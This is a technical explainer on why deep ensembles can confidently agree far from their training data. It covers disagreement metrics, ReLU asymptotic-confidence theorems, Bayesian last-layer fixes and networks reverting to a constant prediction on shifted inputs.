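# Why deep ensembles can agree with confidence far from their training data

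## What the disagreement of an ensemble measures

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that share an architecture and a training set but start training from different random weights. Averaging the members' predictions usually makes them more accurate, and users treat the spread between members as a measure of uncertainty. If the members give different answers to the same input, none of the answers deserves much trust. The method matters most for inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because a single network often answers those wrongly and with high confidence.

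Disagreement among an ensemble's members isn't always high on unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), who proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained an ensemble on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on NotMNIST, a collection of letters. No letter belongs to any of the ten digit classes, so disagreement should ideally be high for all of them. The members did disagree more on letters that look nothing like digits, but they agreed most closely on the letter I and some versions of J, which look like a 1. This mistake is forgivable, and the researchers considered it sensible behaviour, but anyone relying only on the disagreement scores would have ranked these letters among the safest inputs in the set. Resemblance doesn't explain the other cases described below.

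### How the ensemble works

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The largest probability is the network's confidence. All the probability is divided among the listed classes, so none is left for "none of these". Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive explainer from 2023, describes a digit classifier that labels a shoe a "2" with 100% confidence.

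The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues is short. Train $M$ networks independently, with $M=5$ as the default. Start each from its own random weights and feed it the examples in its own random order. Use a loss that rewards honest probabilities, which the standard cross-entropy loss already does. (They also added adversarial training, meaning training on slightly perturbed copies of the inputs, but judged it not strictly necessary.) Then average the members' probabilities:

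$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_1(y\mid x)+p_2(y\mid x)+\dots+p_M(y\mid x)}{M}$$

Every member of a deep ensemble trains on the whole dataset. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" reports that performance got worse when each network trained on its own random resample of the data, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The members therefore differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples, so any disagreement must come from those two things.

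Uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise in the outcome itself and more data doesn't remove it, or epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could remove. If several networks fit the training data equally well but give different answers at a new input, the data haven't settled the answer there, so their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. There is also a Bayesian argument for this reading. As Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Bayesian inference would keep every setting of the weights that is plausible given the data, weighted by its plausibility, and networks trained from different seeds tend to end up in separate regions of low loss. A few ensemble members then serve as a rough sample of the plausible solutions. According to Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles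 of Ensembles*, this requires a training procedure that responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way.

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is decent evidence that the data don't determine the answer. But the members may agree for reasons unrelated to the data, so their agreement is not evidence that the data determine the answer.

### Measuring the spread

For regression, where the output is a number, each member predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. The variance of the ensemble then splits into two parts:

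$$\sigma_*^2(x)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The spread of an ensemble's predictions alone can greatly understate its error, even on familiar data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks with squared error on a dataset of song release years and built 80% intervals from only the spread of their predictions. These intervals contained about 20% of the test observations.

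For classification with $K$ classes, the closest analogue is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes:

$$V(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(k\mid x)-\bar p(k\mid x)\big)^2$$

$V$ runs from 0 to $(K-1)/K$. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles that forecast El Niño, points out that $V$ equals the amount by which the ensemble beats its average member on the Brier score, the squared error of predicted probabilities. So where the members agree exactly, averaging them does not reduce their error, even if they are all wrong.

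The other two common measures use entropy, which is zero when a distribution puts everything on one class and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all classes are equally likely. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it measures total uncertainty:

$$H[\bar p]=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p(k\mid x)\ln \bar p(k\mid x)$$

Mutual information subtracts the members' own average entropy and leaves the part due to disagreement:

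$$I(x)=H[\bar p]-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[p_m]$$

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write mutual information as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from the ensemble's, where the divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Mutual information is therefore zero exactly when all members output identical probabilities, whatever those probabilities are.

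An example with three members and two classes, A and B, illustrates the consequences. Entropies use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Members' probabilities for A | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.663 | 0.639 | 0.056 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

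In the bottom row, each member gives one class a high probability, but one member favors a different class from the others, so mutual information is high. In the other two rows, mutual information and variance are both zero, whether all three members give A a probability of 0.5, and so don't distinguish it from B, or all three give it 0.99. Only the 0.99 row shows confident agreement, where all members give the same class a probability near one.

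Predictive entropy distinguishes members that are all unsure from members that agree confidently, so shared uncertainty is a fairly mild problem. Xia and Bouganis trained five image classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on pictures from elsewhere. The members were individually unsure about many of these pictures, which kept mutual information low, because it is high only when members disagree confidently. Mutual information was therefore a poor detector, but entropy still worked.

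Ensemble disagreement can't flag an unfamiliar input when the members agree confidently. If they all assign 0.99 to "1" for a letter I, the entropy, mutual information and variance are the same as for a cleanly written 1 with the same predictions. No other formula that takes only the members' probabilities as input can distinguish the two. (Scores that use the logits have slightly more information, since softmax discards any constant added to all of them.) *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, says that ensemble disagreement contains "no explicit comparison with the training inputs".

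Mutual information has a separate weakness, which Gillis and Trappenberg credit Wimmer and colleagues with identifying. It can be low when members disagree but each is uncertain. For example, if three members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, they don't agree on which class is more likely, yet their mutual information is only about 0.013.

### What the random seed leaves free

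The training loss depends only on a network's outputs at the training inputs, so two networks that match on those inputs get the same loss however they differ elsewhere. The usual claim that ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs starts from this fact. Google PAIR, for instance, argues that nothing constrains a model away from the training data, so different models will make different predictions there.

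Ensemble members can agree far from the training data even though the data don't constrain them there. They share an architecture, a loss, an optimiser, a learning rate and a distribution of starting weights, all of which influence what a network predicts away from the training inputs. Suppose each member is a straight line fitted to the same two points. Gradient descent reaches the same line from any starting slope, so the members agree perfectly at any distance from the points. They agree because they are all straight lines, and two points can't show whether a straight line is the right model.

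Neural networks are much more flexible than lines, so how far this carries over is an empirical matter, but it clearly does sometimes. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tests an ensemble of three networks on 2,000 points from Two Moons, a standard toy problem in which the two classes form interlocking crescents in the plane. Predictive entropy was high only along the boundary between the classes. The ensemble was certain everywhere else, including in parts of the plane with no data. The paper's explanation is that the dataset is so simple that all members generalise in the same way. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) reports the same pattern and describes the ensemble's uncertainty as following distance from the decision boundary, whereas the user wants it to follow distance from the data.

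Different weights do not guarantee different functions, either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that members with different weights made nearly the same predictions, and that they kept agreeing on shifted inputs where their errors grew.

At an unfamiliar input, an ensemble's disagreement measures how much the random draws at the start and during training still affect the output after training. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves theorems about this for two extreme regimes. In the first, the training objective completely determines the predictor. If the data leave it equally likely that A occurs 99% of the time or 1% of the time at some input, an ensemble that represented this properly would have half its members at 0.99 and half at 0.01, for a mutual information of about 0.64 nats. But the single best answer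 under the log loss is the average, 0.5, so every well-trained member converges to it and the disagreement vanishes. In the second regime, which is closer to how people train deep ensembles, the networks fit one fixed dataset exactly. Here the disagreement is noise from the starting weights, carried through training, at a scale that depends on an optimisation setting. Epistemic uncertainty doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement in either regime. The theorems show that nothing in the training procedure forces disagreement to be informative, but real ensembles lie somewhere between these extremes, so a particular ensemble's disagreement may still be informative.

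*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to the method. It splits a bootstrap estimate, made by retraining networks on resampled data, into a part due to which data were sampled and a part due to randomness in training. Deep ensembles capture only the training part, but that part appeared to be the larger one in the paper's experiments. This plausibly explains why ensembles work as often as they do. It is less help in explaining confident agreement, because the bootstrap also compares trained networks, so its estimate will also be close to zero at an input where they all give the same answer.

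### Three meanings of "far from the data"

Papers on this subject use "far from the training data" to describe at least three different situations, and results about one often don't transfer to another.

In the most literal sense, an input is far from the training data when its values are extreme. We can prove theorems about what a network does as an ordinary input $x$ is multiplied by a number that grows to infinity. This case can arise with sensor readings or medical measurements that have no natural upper limit. It is less relevant to photographs, whose pixel values stay within a fixed range.

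Most experiments train the networks on one dataset and test them on another, such as letters after digits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained on SVHN, a set of photographed digits, and tested on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles. The images in both sets are the same size, so the test images are unfamiliar because of their content. Models can still predict correctly on data from an unfamiliar source. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) reports tests of models on groups of patients absent from their training data. Ensembles didn't generally assign these groups higher uncertainty, and patients admitted for planned treatment received lower uncertainty than the ordinary test set. However, the models also tended to predict well on the groups with low uncertainty.

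The remaining meaning of "far" is distance inside the network. The layers of a classifier before the last one form a feature map, which turns the input into a vector, and the last layer receives only that vector. An input is far in feature space if its vector is far from the vectors of all the training inputs. An image from a completely unrelated dataset can still have a vector right next to that of a familiar image, and the last layer then cannot treat the two differently. Each member of the ensemble has its own feature map, so the same image can be far for one member and near for another.

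The mechanisms behind confident agreement concern different ones of these situations. The result on the certainty of ReLU networks, whose units pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, concerns inputs with extreme values. Falling back on a constant prediction and relying on the same simple features mostly concern inputs from another source. The mapping of new inputs onto familiar feature vectors concerns inputs whose content is foreign but whose features are close to those of the training data. Network width is harder to place because it changes how much the random seed matters, which can affect disagreement on any input, including familiar ones.

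## Certainty of ReLU networks far from the data

Networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units) become certain of a single class once an input is far enough out in almost any direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for single networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If all members of an ensemble become certain of the same class, every measure of disagreement between them falls to zero.

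### A ReLU network is linear in pieces

At a given input, each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on, so that it passes its value to the next layer, or off, so that it outputs zero. While no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds fixed vectors. Its logits are then an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

$$f(x)=Vx+a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row per class. Row $v_k$ contains the slopes of class $k$'s logit, the rates at which this logit changes as each input feature grows.

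A linear region is a part of input space on which $V$ and $a$ stay the same. For a given pattern of on and off units, each unit contributes one linear inequality that the input must satisfy, so a region is an intersection of half-spaces. It is therefore convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it. There are finitely many regions, because $N$ units have at most $2^N$ on/off patterns. ReLU networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling are also piecewise affine, and these include many standard image classifiers.

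Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ and two classes, A and B. With two classes only the difference between the logits matters, and here it is

$$g(x)=2\max(0,x-1)-\max(0,x-3)-2.$$

The probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, where $g(x)$ is $-2$ below 1, $2x-4$ between 1 and 3, and $x-1$ above 3. Suppose the training data lie between 0 and 4, with B below 2 and A above. At $x=4$ the network gives A a probability of 0.95, which is reasonable. At $x=10$ the probability is 0.9999, and at $x=100$ it differs from 1 by about $10^{-43}$. The network becomes this certain because $g$ keeps rising linearly beyond the data.

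### Why the confidence tends to 1

Multiplying any input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it along a ray from the origin. Hein and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.1 that this ray eventually enters one linear region and never leaves it. The proof uses only the two properties above. Each region is convex, so it contains the segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave a region and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times. The same argument works for a ray that starts at a training point.

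In the last region the logits are affine with a fixed $V$ and $a$, so along the ray each one is a straight line in $\alpha$:

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$$

Let $k^*$ be the class whose line is steepest, meaning the class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{k^*}}$ gives its probability:

$$p(k^*\mid \alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}\exp\big(-\alpha\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}\big)}$$

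Each inner product in the sum is positive, so as $\alpha$ grows every exponential goes to zero and the probability goes to 1. This is Theorem 3.1. The constants $a_l$ affect how far out the probability gets close to 1, but not the limit. The winning class is the one whose line has the largest slope, and it may not be the correct class.

The theorem requires only that no two rows of $V$ be identical in any region. Even then it covers only "almost any" $x$, because two classes can have exactly equal slopes along particular directions, such as a direction parallel to a decision boundary. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless the network's output is constant. The tiny network above violates it. For inputs below 1, the difference between the logits is constant, so A and B have the same slope, and the network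 gives B a probability of 0.88 at both $-10$ and $-10{,}000$.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant $T$. Along a ray, the network then becomes certain roughly $T$ times farther out, but its confidence still tends to 1. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help, because confidence is high on these inputs. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose predictions provably approach an even split between classes far from the data.

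They also measured how much an input must be scaled up before the network becomes nearly certain. They multiplied each of many images of uniform random noise by a growing factor and recorded the smallest factor at which the network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN. A network can therefore become nearly certain after fairly little scaling, at least on inputs that already look nothing like the training set. Their own training scheme, which penalises confidence on noise, raised the factor for three of the four datasets, but enough scaling still produced certainty.

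### Several networks on the same ray

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument to ensembles and to the scores computed from them. They were concerned with medical data, where a single measurement may drift outside its usual range, so they let one feature grow and held the others fixed. Hein and colleagues had scaled the whole input. By the same convexity argument, each member ends up in a last region of its own. Ulmer and Cinà assume that each member's slope matrix $V$ in that region has no zero entries. Every logit then goes to plus or minus infinity as the feature grows, and the softmax saturates, so small changes to the input stop affecting the probabilities.

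Their Theorem 1 states that, under this assumption, the largest class probability, the variance of the members' probabilities, the predictive entropy and the mutual information all settle at fixed values as the feature grows. An ensemble's uncertainty therefore doesn't keep rising as an input moves further from the training data, although anyone using it to detect distant inputs would want it to.

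For the probabilities to saturate, the growing feature must have a different slope for each class, which the assumption about zeros does not guarantee. If the logits are $x_1+2x_2$ for A and $x_1+x_2$ for B, all four slopes are non-zero, but the difference between the logits stays at $x_2$ as $x_1$ grows, so the probabilities never saturate. Ulmer and Cinà require different slopes in a separate result (Proposition 2), which shows that one network's probability for a single class tends to 1. The scores settle whether or not the slopes differ, because the softmax of logits that are straight lines always approaches a limit.

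Ulmer and Cinà conclude that models meeting the conditions can't reliably detect OOD inputs. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because the fixed value that the score approaches could be near the score's maximum, in which case it would flag every distant input. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that this value depends on how much the ensemble members disagree, and leave the relation for later work.

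### How the members vote

Suppose there are two classes, A and B. Along a given ray, let $s_m$ be the slope of member $m$'s logit difference, A minus B, in the last of that member's linear regions that the ray enters. If $s_m$ is positive, the member's probability for A tends to 1. If it is negative, the probability for B does. If no slope is zero, the average probability for A in an ensemble of five networks therefore tends to the fraction of members with positive slope.

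Let $q_k$ be the share of members that predict class $k$. The variance then tends to $1-\sum_k q_k^2$, and predictive entropy and mutual information both tend to $-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy, which tends to zero because each member's prediction becomes certain.

The remaining question is how often the votes differ. As an invented example, suppose that the slope along some ray follows a normal distribution over random seeds, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. A slope is positive with probability 0.977, because zero lies two standard deviations below the mean, so all five members vote alike with probability $0.977^5\approx 0.89$. If the mean slope is 0, each slope is equally likely to be positive or negative, and all five members vote alike with probability $2/32=0.0625$.

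| Vote of five members | Ensemble's confidence | Entropy and mutual information (nats) | Variance | Probability, mean slope 1 | Probability, mean slope 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.0625 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.104 | 0.3125 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.625 |

With two classes, entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, so even a 4–1 vote produces a strong signal. A unanimous vote produces no signal, and votes are usually unanimous when the mean slope is 1.

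The members can predict the same class even as their logits move further apart. Suppose the five slopes are 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, with no constant term. At $\alpha=1$ the logit differences have a standard deviation of 0.42 and the mutual information is 0.017 nats. At $\alpha=10$ the standard deviation is 4.2 and the mutual information is 0.005 nats. At $\alpha=100$ the standard deviation is 42 and the mutual information is below $10^{-17}$ nats. The logit differences then range from 40 to 160, so the members disagree widely about the odds, but they all give A a probability of almost exactly 1.

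For an ensemble of a given size, the probability that its members are unanimous depends only on the ratio of the mean slope to its standard deviation. Five members are unanimous with probability 0.42 when the ratio is 1 and 0.99 when it is 3. Adding members lowers this probability slowly. At the original ratio of 2, ten members are unanimous with probability 0.79 and a hundred with probability 0.10. Even an infinitely large ensemble would have a mutual information of only 0.11 nats, because just 2.3% of its members would vote for B.

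The theorems don't constrain this ratio, which depends on how much the data and the shared training recipe determine the slope, and how much it varies with the seed. Where a ray leaves the data through the middle of class A, every accurate member has a logit difference that favours A, and that difference probably grows with distance. All members will then predict A along the ray unless units that switch further out reverse the slope. Where a ray leaves near the boundary between the classes, small differences between seeds can make the slope favour either class.

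Suppose that in two dimensions the boundary between two classes runs off to infinity at both ends, and two ensemble members differ by 10 degrees on the direction of each end. Far out, the members disagree on 20 of the 360 degrees and agree with near certainty on the other 340. The two wedges where they disagree widen with distance, but their share of all directions stays at about 6%.

Ulmer and Cinà saw much the same pattern using 500 training points from Two Moons and networks with three hidden layers of 25 units. A single network's confidence was constant over vast open-ended areas, except along the decision boundary, as the theory would suggest. Only about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero in the slope matrix, all of them in one corner region. For an ordinary ensemble, the variance of the members' probabilities barely changed across the plane. Predictive entropy was high in a band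 around the boundary, which was fuzzier than for a single network because the members' boundaries didn't coincide. Mutual information did somewhat better. It was lowest around the training data, but a tube-shaped region of low values extended into places with no data. This effect was weaker for the ensemble than for Monte Carlo dropout (which switches off random units of one network at prediction time), and it nearly vanished in anchored ensembles, whose training pushes members apart.

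These plots cover one toy problem, so they can't establish how often members agree on real data. But they match the earlier tests in which an ensemble on Two Moons was uncertain only along the boundary. They also suggest that this happens because the members extend nearly the same boundary in straight lines, and so disagree only in thin wedges.

### The same slopes in regression

In regression there is no softmax, and the same slopes have the opposite effect. If each member's prediction along the ray is $s_m\alpha+a_m$, then far out the variance between members is approximately

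$$\alpha^2\cdot\frac1M\sum_m(s_m-\bar s)^2.$$

With the slopes drawn as before, the standard deviation of the predictions is about $0.5\alpha$, so it is around 5 at $\alpha=10$ and 50 at $\alpha=100$. Nearly all the slopes are positive, but any difference between them makes the spread grow in proportion to distance.

So a result about an ensemble of ReLU regressors far from its data is poor evidence about an ensemble of ReLU classifiers, even one with the same architecture. But regression ensembles can also be overconfident far from their data. Members that learn the same slope, like the straight lines fitted to two points in the previous section, agree at any distance. The spread between members also reflects only how much their straight-line extrapolations differ, and the true relation may bend away from all of them. If the regressors squash their outputs into a fixed range, as one might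 for a percentage, the spread no longer keeps growing with distance, for the same reason as in classifiers.

Measuring the spread of a classifier's logits would recover the growth along a ray, but a large spread could mean either a distant input or an easy one. Logits can also be large, and differ a good deal between members, for a familiar input well inside its class.

### Gaussian uncertainty over the weights

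An ensemble of five networks can miss a minority prediction because, by chance, none of the five makes it. Averaging over a whole distribution of weights avoids this problem. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed binary classifiers whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution. Their experiments mostly used a Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the weights of an already trained network and sets the covariance from the curvature of the loss there. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss barely changes.

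Treating the network as approximately linear in its weights, the logit difference at an input $x$ has some mean $m(x)$ and variance $v(x)$. A standard approximation, which replaces the logistic function with a rescaled normal distribution function, then gives the averaged probability of A:

$$p(A\mid x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

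Along a ray, the mean grows like $\alpha$ and the variance like $\alpha^2$. The square root of the variance therefore also grows like $\alpha$, which cancels the growth of the mean, so the probability approaches a constant. An ordinary network has zero variance, so nothing cancels the growth of the mean and the probability goes to 1.

In the slope example the approximation gives $\sigma\big(1/(0.5\sqrt{\pi/8})\big)\approx 0.96$. The exact limit is 0.977, the share of positive slopes, because far from the data the probability of A under each network drawn from the distribution tends to 0 or 1. Both values are well above one half, the ideal for an input the training data give no information about, and a user who trusted any answer with confidence above 0.95 would still accept this one. The exact limit would fall to 0.6 only if the standard deviation of the slopes were nearly four times their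 mean.

Kristiadi and colleagues' theorems give upper bounds on the approximate limit. Theorem 2.4 treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and leaves the rest of the network fixed. The limit is then at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, meaning the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. To see why, write the last layer's input far out as $\alpha u$, ignoring constants. The mean is $\alpha\mu^\top u$, which is at most $\alpha\|\mu\|\|u\|$, and the variance is $\alpha^2u^\top\Sigma u$, which is at least $\alpha^2\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\|u\|^2$. Dividing one by the square root of the other removes both $\alpha$ and $u$. Theorem 2.3 gives a similar bound when all layers are uncertain. There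 the length of the network's slope vector in the last region replaces $\|\mu\|$, and the denominator gains a factor for how strongly that slope responds to changes in the weights.

The "just a bit" in the paper's title refers to the last-layer result, since making one layer Bayesian takes little compute. With the Gaussian centred on the trained weights, the approximation also leaves the binary classifier's decision boundary unchanged, so accuracy doesn't drop. However, the bound can rule out almost nothing. If the last layer's mean weights have length 10 and the smallest variance is 1, it guarantees only that the limiting confidence is at most about $1-10^{-7}$.

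The measured results were much better than the bound guarantees. Kristiadi and colleagues built binary tasks from the two most easily confused classes of each dataset and tested on uniform noise multiplied by 100. The ordinary networks had an average confidence between 98.8% and 100%. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, average confidence ranged from 50.6% for CIFAR-10 to 67.5% for MNIST. Part of this success comes from tuning, because they chose the width of the prior to give high confidence on held-out familiar data and low confidence on uniform noise, and the test inputs were the same kind of noise, scaled up. One drawback is that confidence on familiar MNIST digits also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4%.

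With all the classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method gave an average confidence of 17.4% on CIFAR-10, where an even split would be 10%, and 5.9% on CIFAR-100, where it would be 1%. On MNIST it gave 99.9%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 100%, while a Laplace approximation over all layers gave 55.6%. The MNIST result doesn't contradict the theorems, which cover only two classes, but it shows that a network can be Bayesian in its last layer and still be nearly certain far from the data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, attributes the remaining overconfidence to the quadratic growth of the variance. It adds features that make the variance grow cubically, so that confidence approaches an even split far from the data.

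### Where the theory stops applying

All of these results require piecewise affine networks and inputs that can grow without limit. Many networks now in use fail to meet one of these two conditions.

**Smooth activations.** The GELU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Like the ReLU, it is close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, but it has no kink, so a GELU network has no linear regions. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. The certainty does carry over in the limit along a ray, because the GELU and the ReLU never differ by more than about 0.17 at the same input. In a network with fixed weights, each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most a fixed factor and adds at most about 0.17 per unit. The logits of a GELU network therefore stay within a constant distance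 of those of the ReLU network with the same weights, however extreme the input. If the ReLU network's logits separate in proportion to $\alpha$, the GELU network's logits do too, and the probability of the same winning class tends to 1.

The effect of normalisation layers depends on their type. Batch normalisation rescales activations with statistics stored during training. These are constants at prediction time, so the layer is just another affine map and the theorems still apply. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, computes the mean and standard deviation of a layer's activations separately for each input, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Apart from a learned rescaling, the result is a vector with the same norm for every input. If every path through the network goes through such a layer, the logits are bounded.

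*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* makes the general claim in its title.

That 2025 paper inserts a linear layer, a layer normalisation and a ReLU into a network that already fits a finite training set.

Ensemble members can still agree confidently when their logits are bounded. A logit difference of 12 gives a probability of 0.999994, and five members can all reach it for the same class. Uncertainty also still settles at a fixed level far along a ray, because the activations there are close to $\alpha u$ for some fixed vector $u$, and layer normalisation maps $\alpha u$ to the same output for every positive $\alpha$. In regression, layer normalisation makes disagreement a worse measure of uncertainty, because each member's prediction approaches a constant and the spread between members stops growing with distance.

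Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. When they tested blurred noise images within this range, average confidence was 46% for the MNIST network, 61% for CIFAR-100, 72% for SVHN and 83% for CIFAR-10. These figures are far too high for meaningless inputs, but lower than the near-certainty in the theorem.

Images that make a network nearly certain can be found within the valid pixel range. When Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise until the network was certain and then clipped the pixels back to between 0 and 1, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. Clipping changes the images a lot, however. At the median scaling factor for SVHN, it sets about 96% of uniformly random pixel values to the maximum, which leaves a nearly blank white image. Hein and colleagues also searched near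 each blurred noise image for the version that gave the highest confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and the average confidence rose to 100% on all four datasets. These were single networks, and a search that targets one network need not fool another trained from a different seed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether five ensemble members would be certain of the same class on such images.

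## Networks that fall back on a constant prediction

A ReLU classifier becomes certain as an input grows without limit, but it often does nearly the opposite on unfamiliar images of ordinary brightness. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that predictions on high-dimensional inputs tend to drift towards one fixed value as the inputs become less like the training data.

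This value is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises the training loss if the network ignores its input:

$$f^*=\arg\min_f\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

The constant prediction depends only on the training labels $y_i$ and the loss $\mathcal L$. With cross-entropy, it is the share of each class among the labels, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. With squared error, it is the average label. For a network that predicts a mean and a variance and is trained with a Gaussian likelihood, it is the mean and variance of all the labels, which is usually a much wider distribution than the network predicts for a familiar input.

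The members of a deep ensemble train on the same labels with the same loss, so they share an optimal constant solution. If they all fall back on it, they will agree.

### How often predictions approach the constant

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data. The shifts included artificial ones, such as added noise or blur, and natural ones, such as sketches in place of photographs or skin images from patients in another country. The image models were convolutional networks and the text model was a small transformer. The training losses were cross-entropy, squared error and the Gaussian likelihood.

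To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from training inputs. Their OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured how far the networks' predictions were from the optimal constant solution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for probabilistic outputs and squared distance otherwise. Across the datasets, architectures and losses, this distance tended to shrink as the OOD score rose.

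For a classifier with $K$ equally common classes, the divergence of a prediction $p$ from the constant is $\ln K-H[p]$. A shrinking distance therefore means only that average entropy rises, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found that classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD inputs. Logits shrinking towards zero could explain this, since they would produce an even split between classes. Shrinking outputs don't explain the regression results, where the Gaussian models predicted a larger variance on more shifted inputs.

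These results are averages over whole test sets, so a minority of inputs could still get near-certain predictions. For Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues also kept only the test reviews that the model misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Models are usually less sure of their mistakes, so this selection favours the hypothesis and would probably bring the predictions closer to the constant on its own.

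Predictions can also move towards a wide distribution but stay too narrow. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, 2023) tested common uncertainty methods on eight image-regression datasets, including the skin images. The methods were well calibrated without a shift, but all of them became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

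Kang and colleagues found two clear exceptions. Adversarial digits, altered to mislead an MNIST classifier, produced predictions further from the constant than ordinary digits did. In networks that estimate age from photographs of faces, predictions moved towards the constant when the images were blurred, but away from it when scattered pixels were set to extreme values. The networks predicted higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because they had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

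Falling back on the constant would sometimes improve an ensemble's likelihood. On PEMS, a task of predicting traffic speeds across a road network, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* reports a negative log-likelihood of 2.39 for an ensemble of five graph networks, where lower is better. A single Gaussian fitted to the training labels, which is the optimal constant solution, scored 1.37. The ensemble predicted the speeds more accurately than the constant, but its uncertainty was low almost everywhere.

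### Why the biases take over

Each layer multiplies its input vector $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$ and applies a nonlinearity. The bias is the same for every input, so the layer's output depends on the network's input only through $W\phi$. After training, $W$ responds strongly to a few directions, and the vectors of training inputs lie mostly along them. The vectors of unfamiliar inputs point partly in other directions, so $W\phi$ is smaller. The signal shrinks further at each layer, until the biases determine most of the output.

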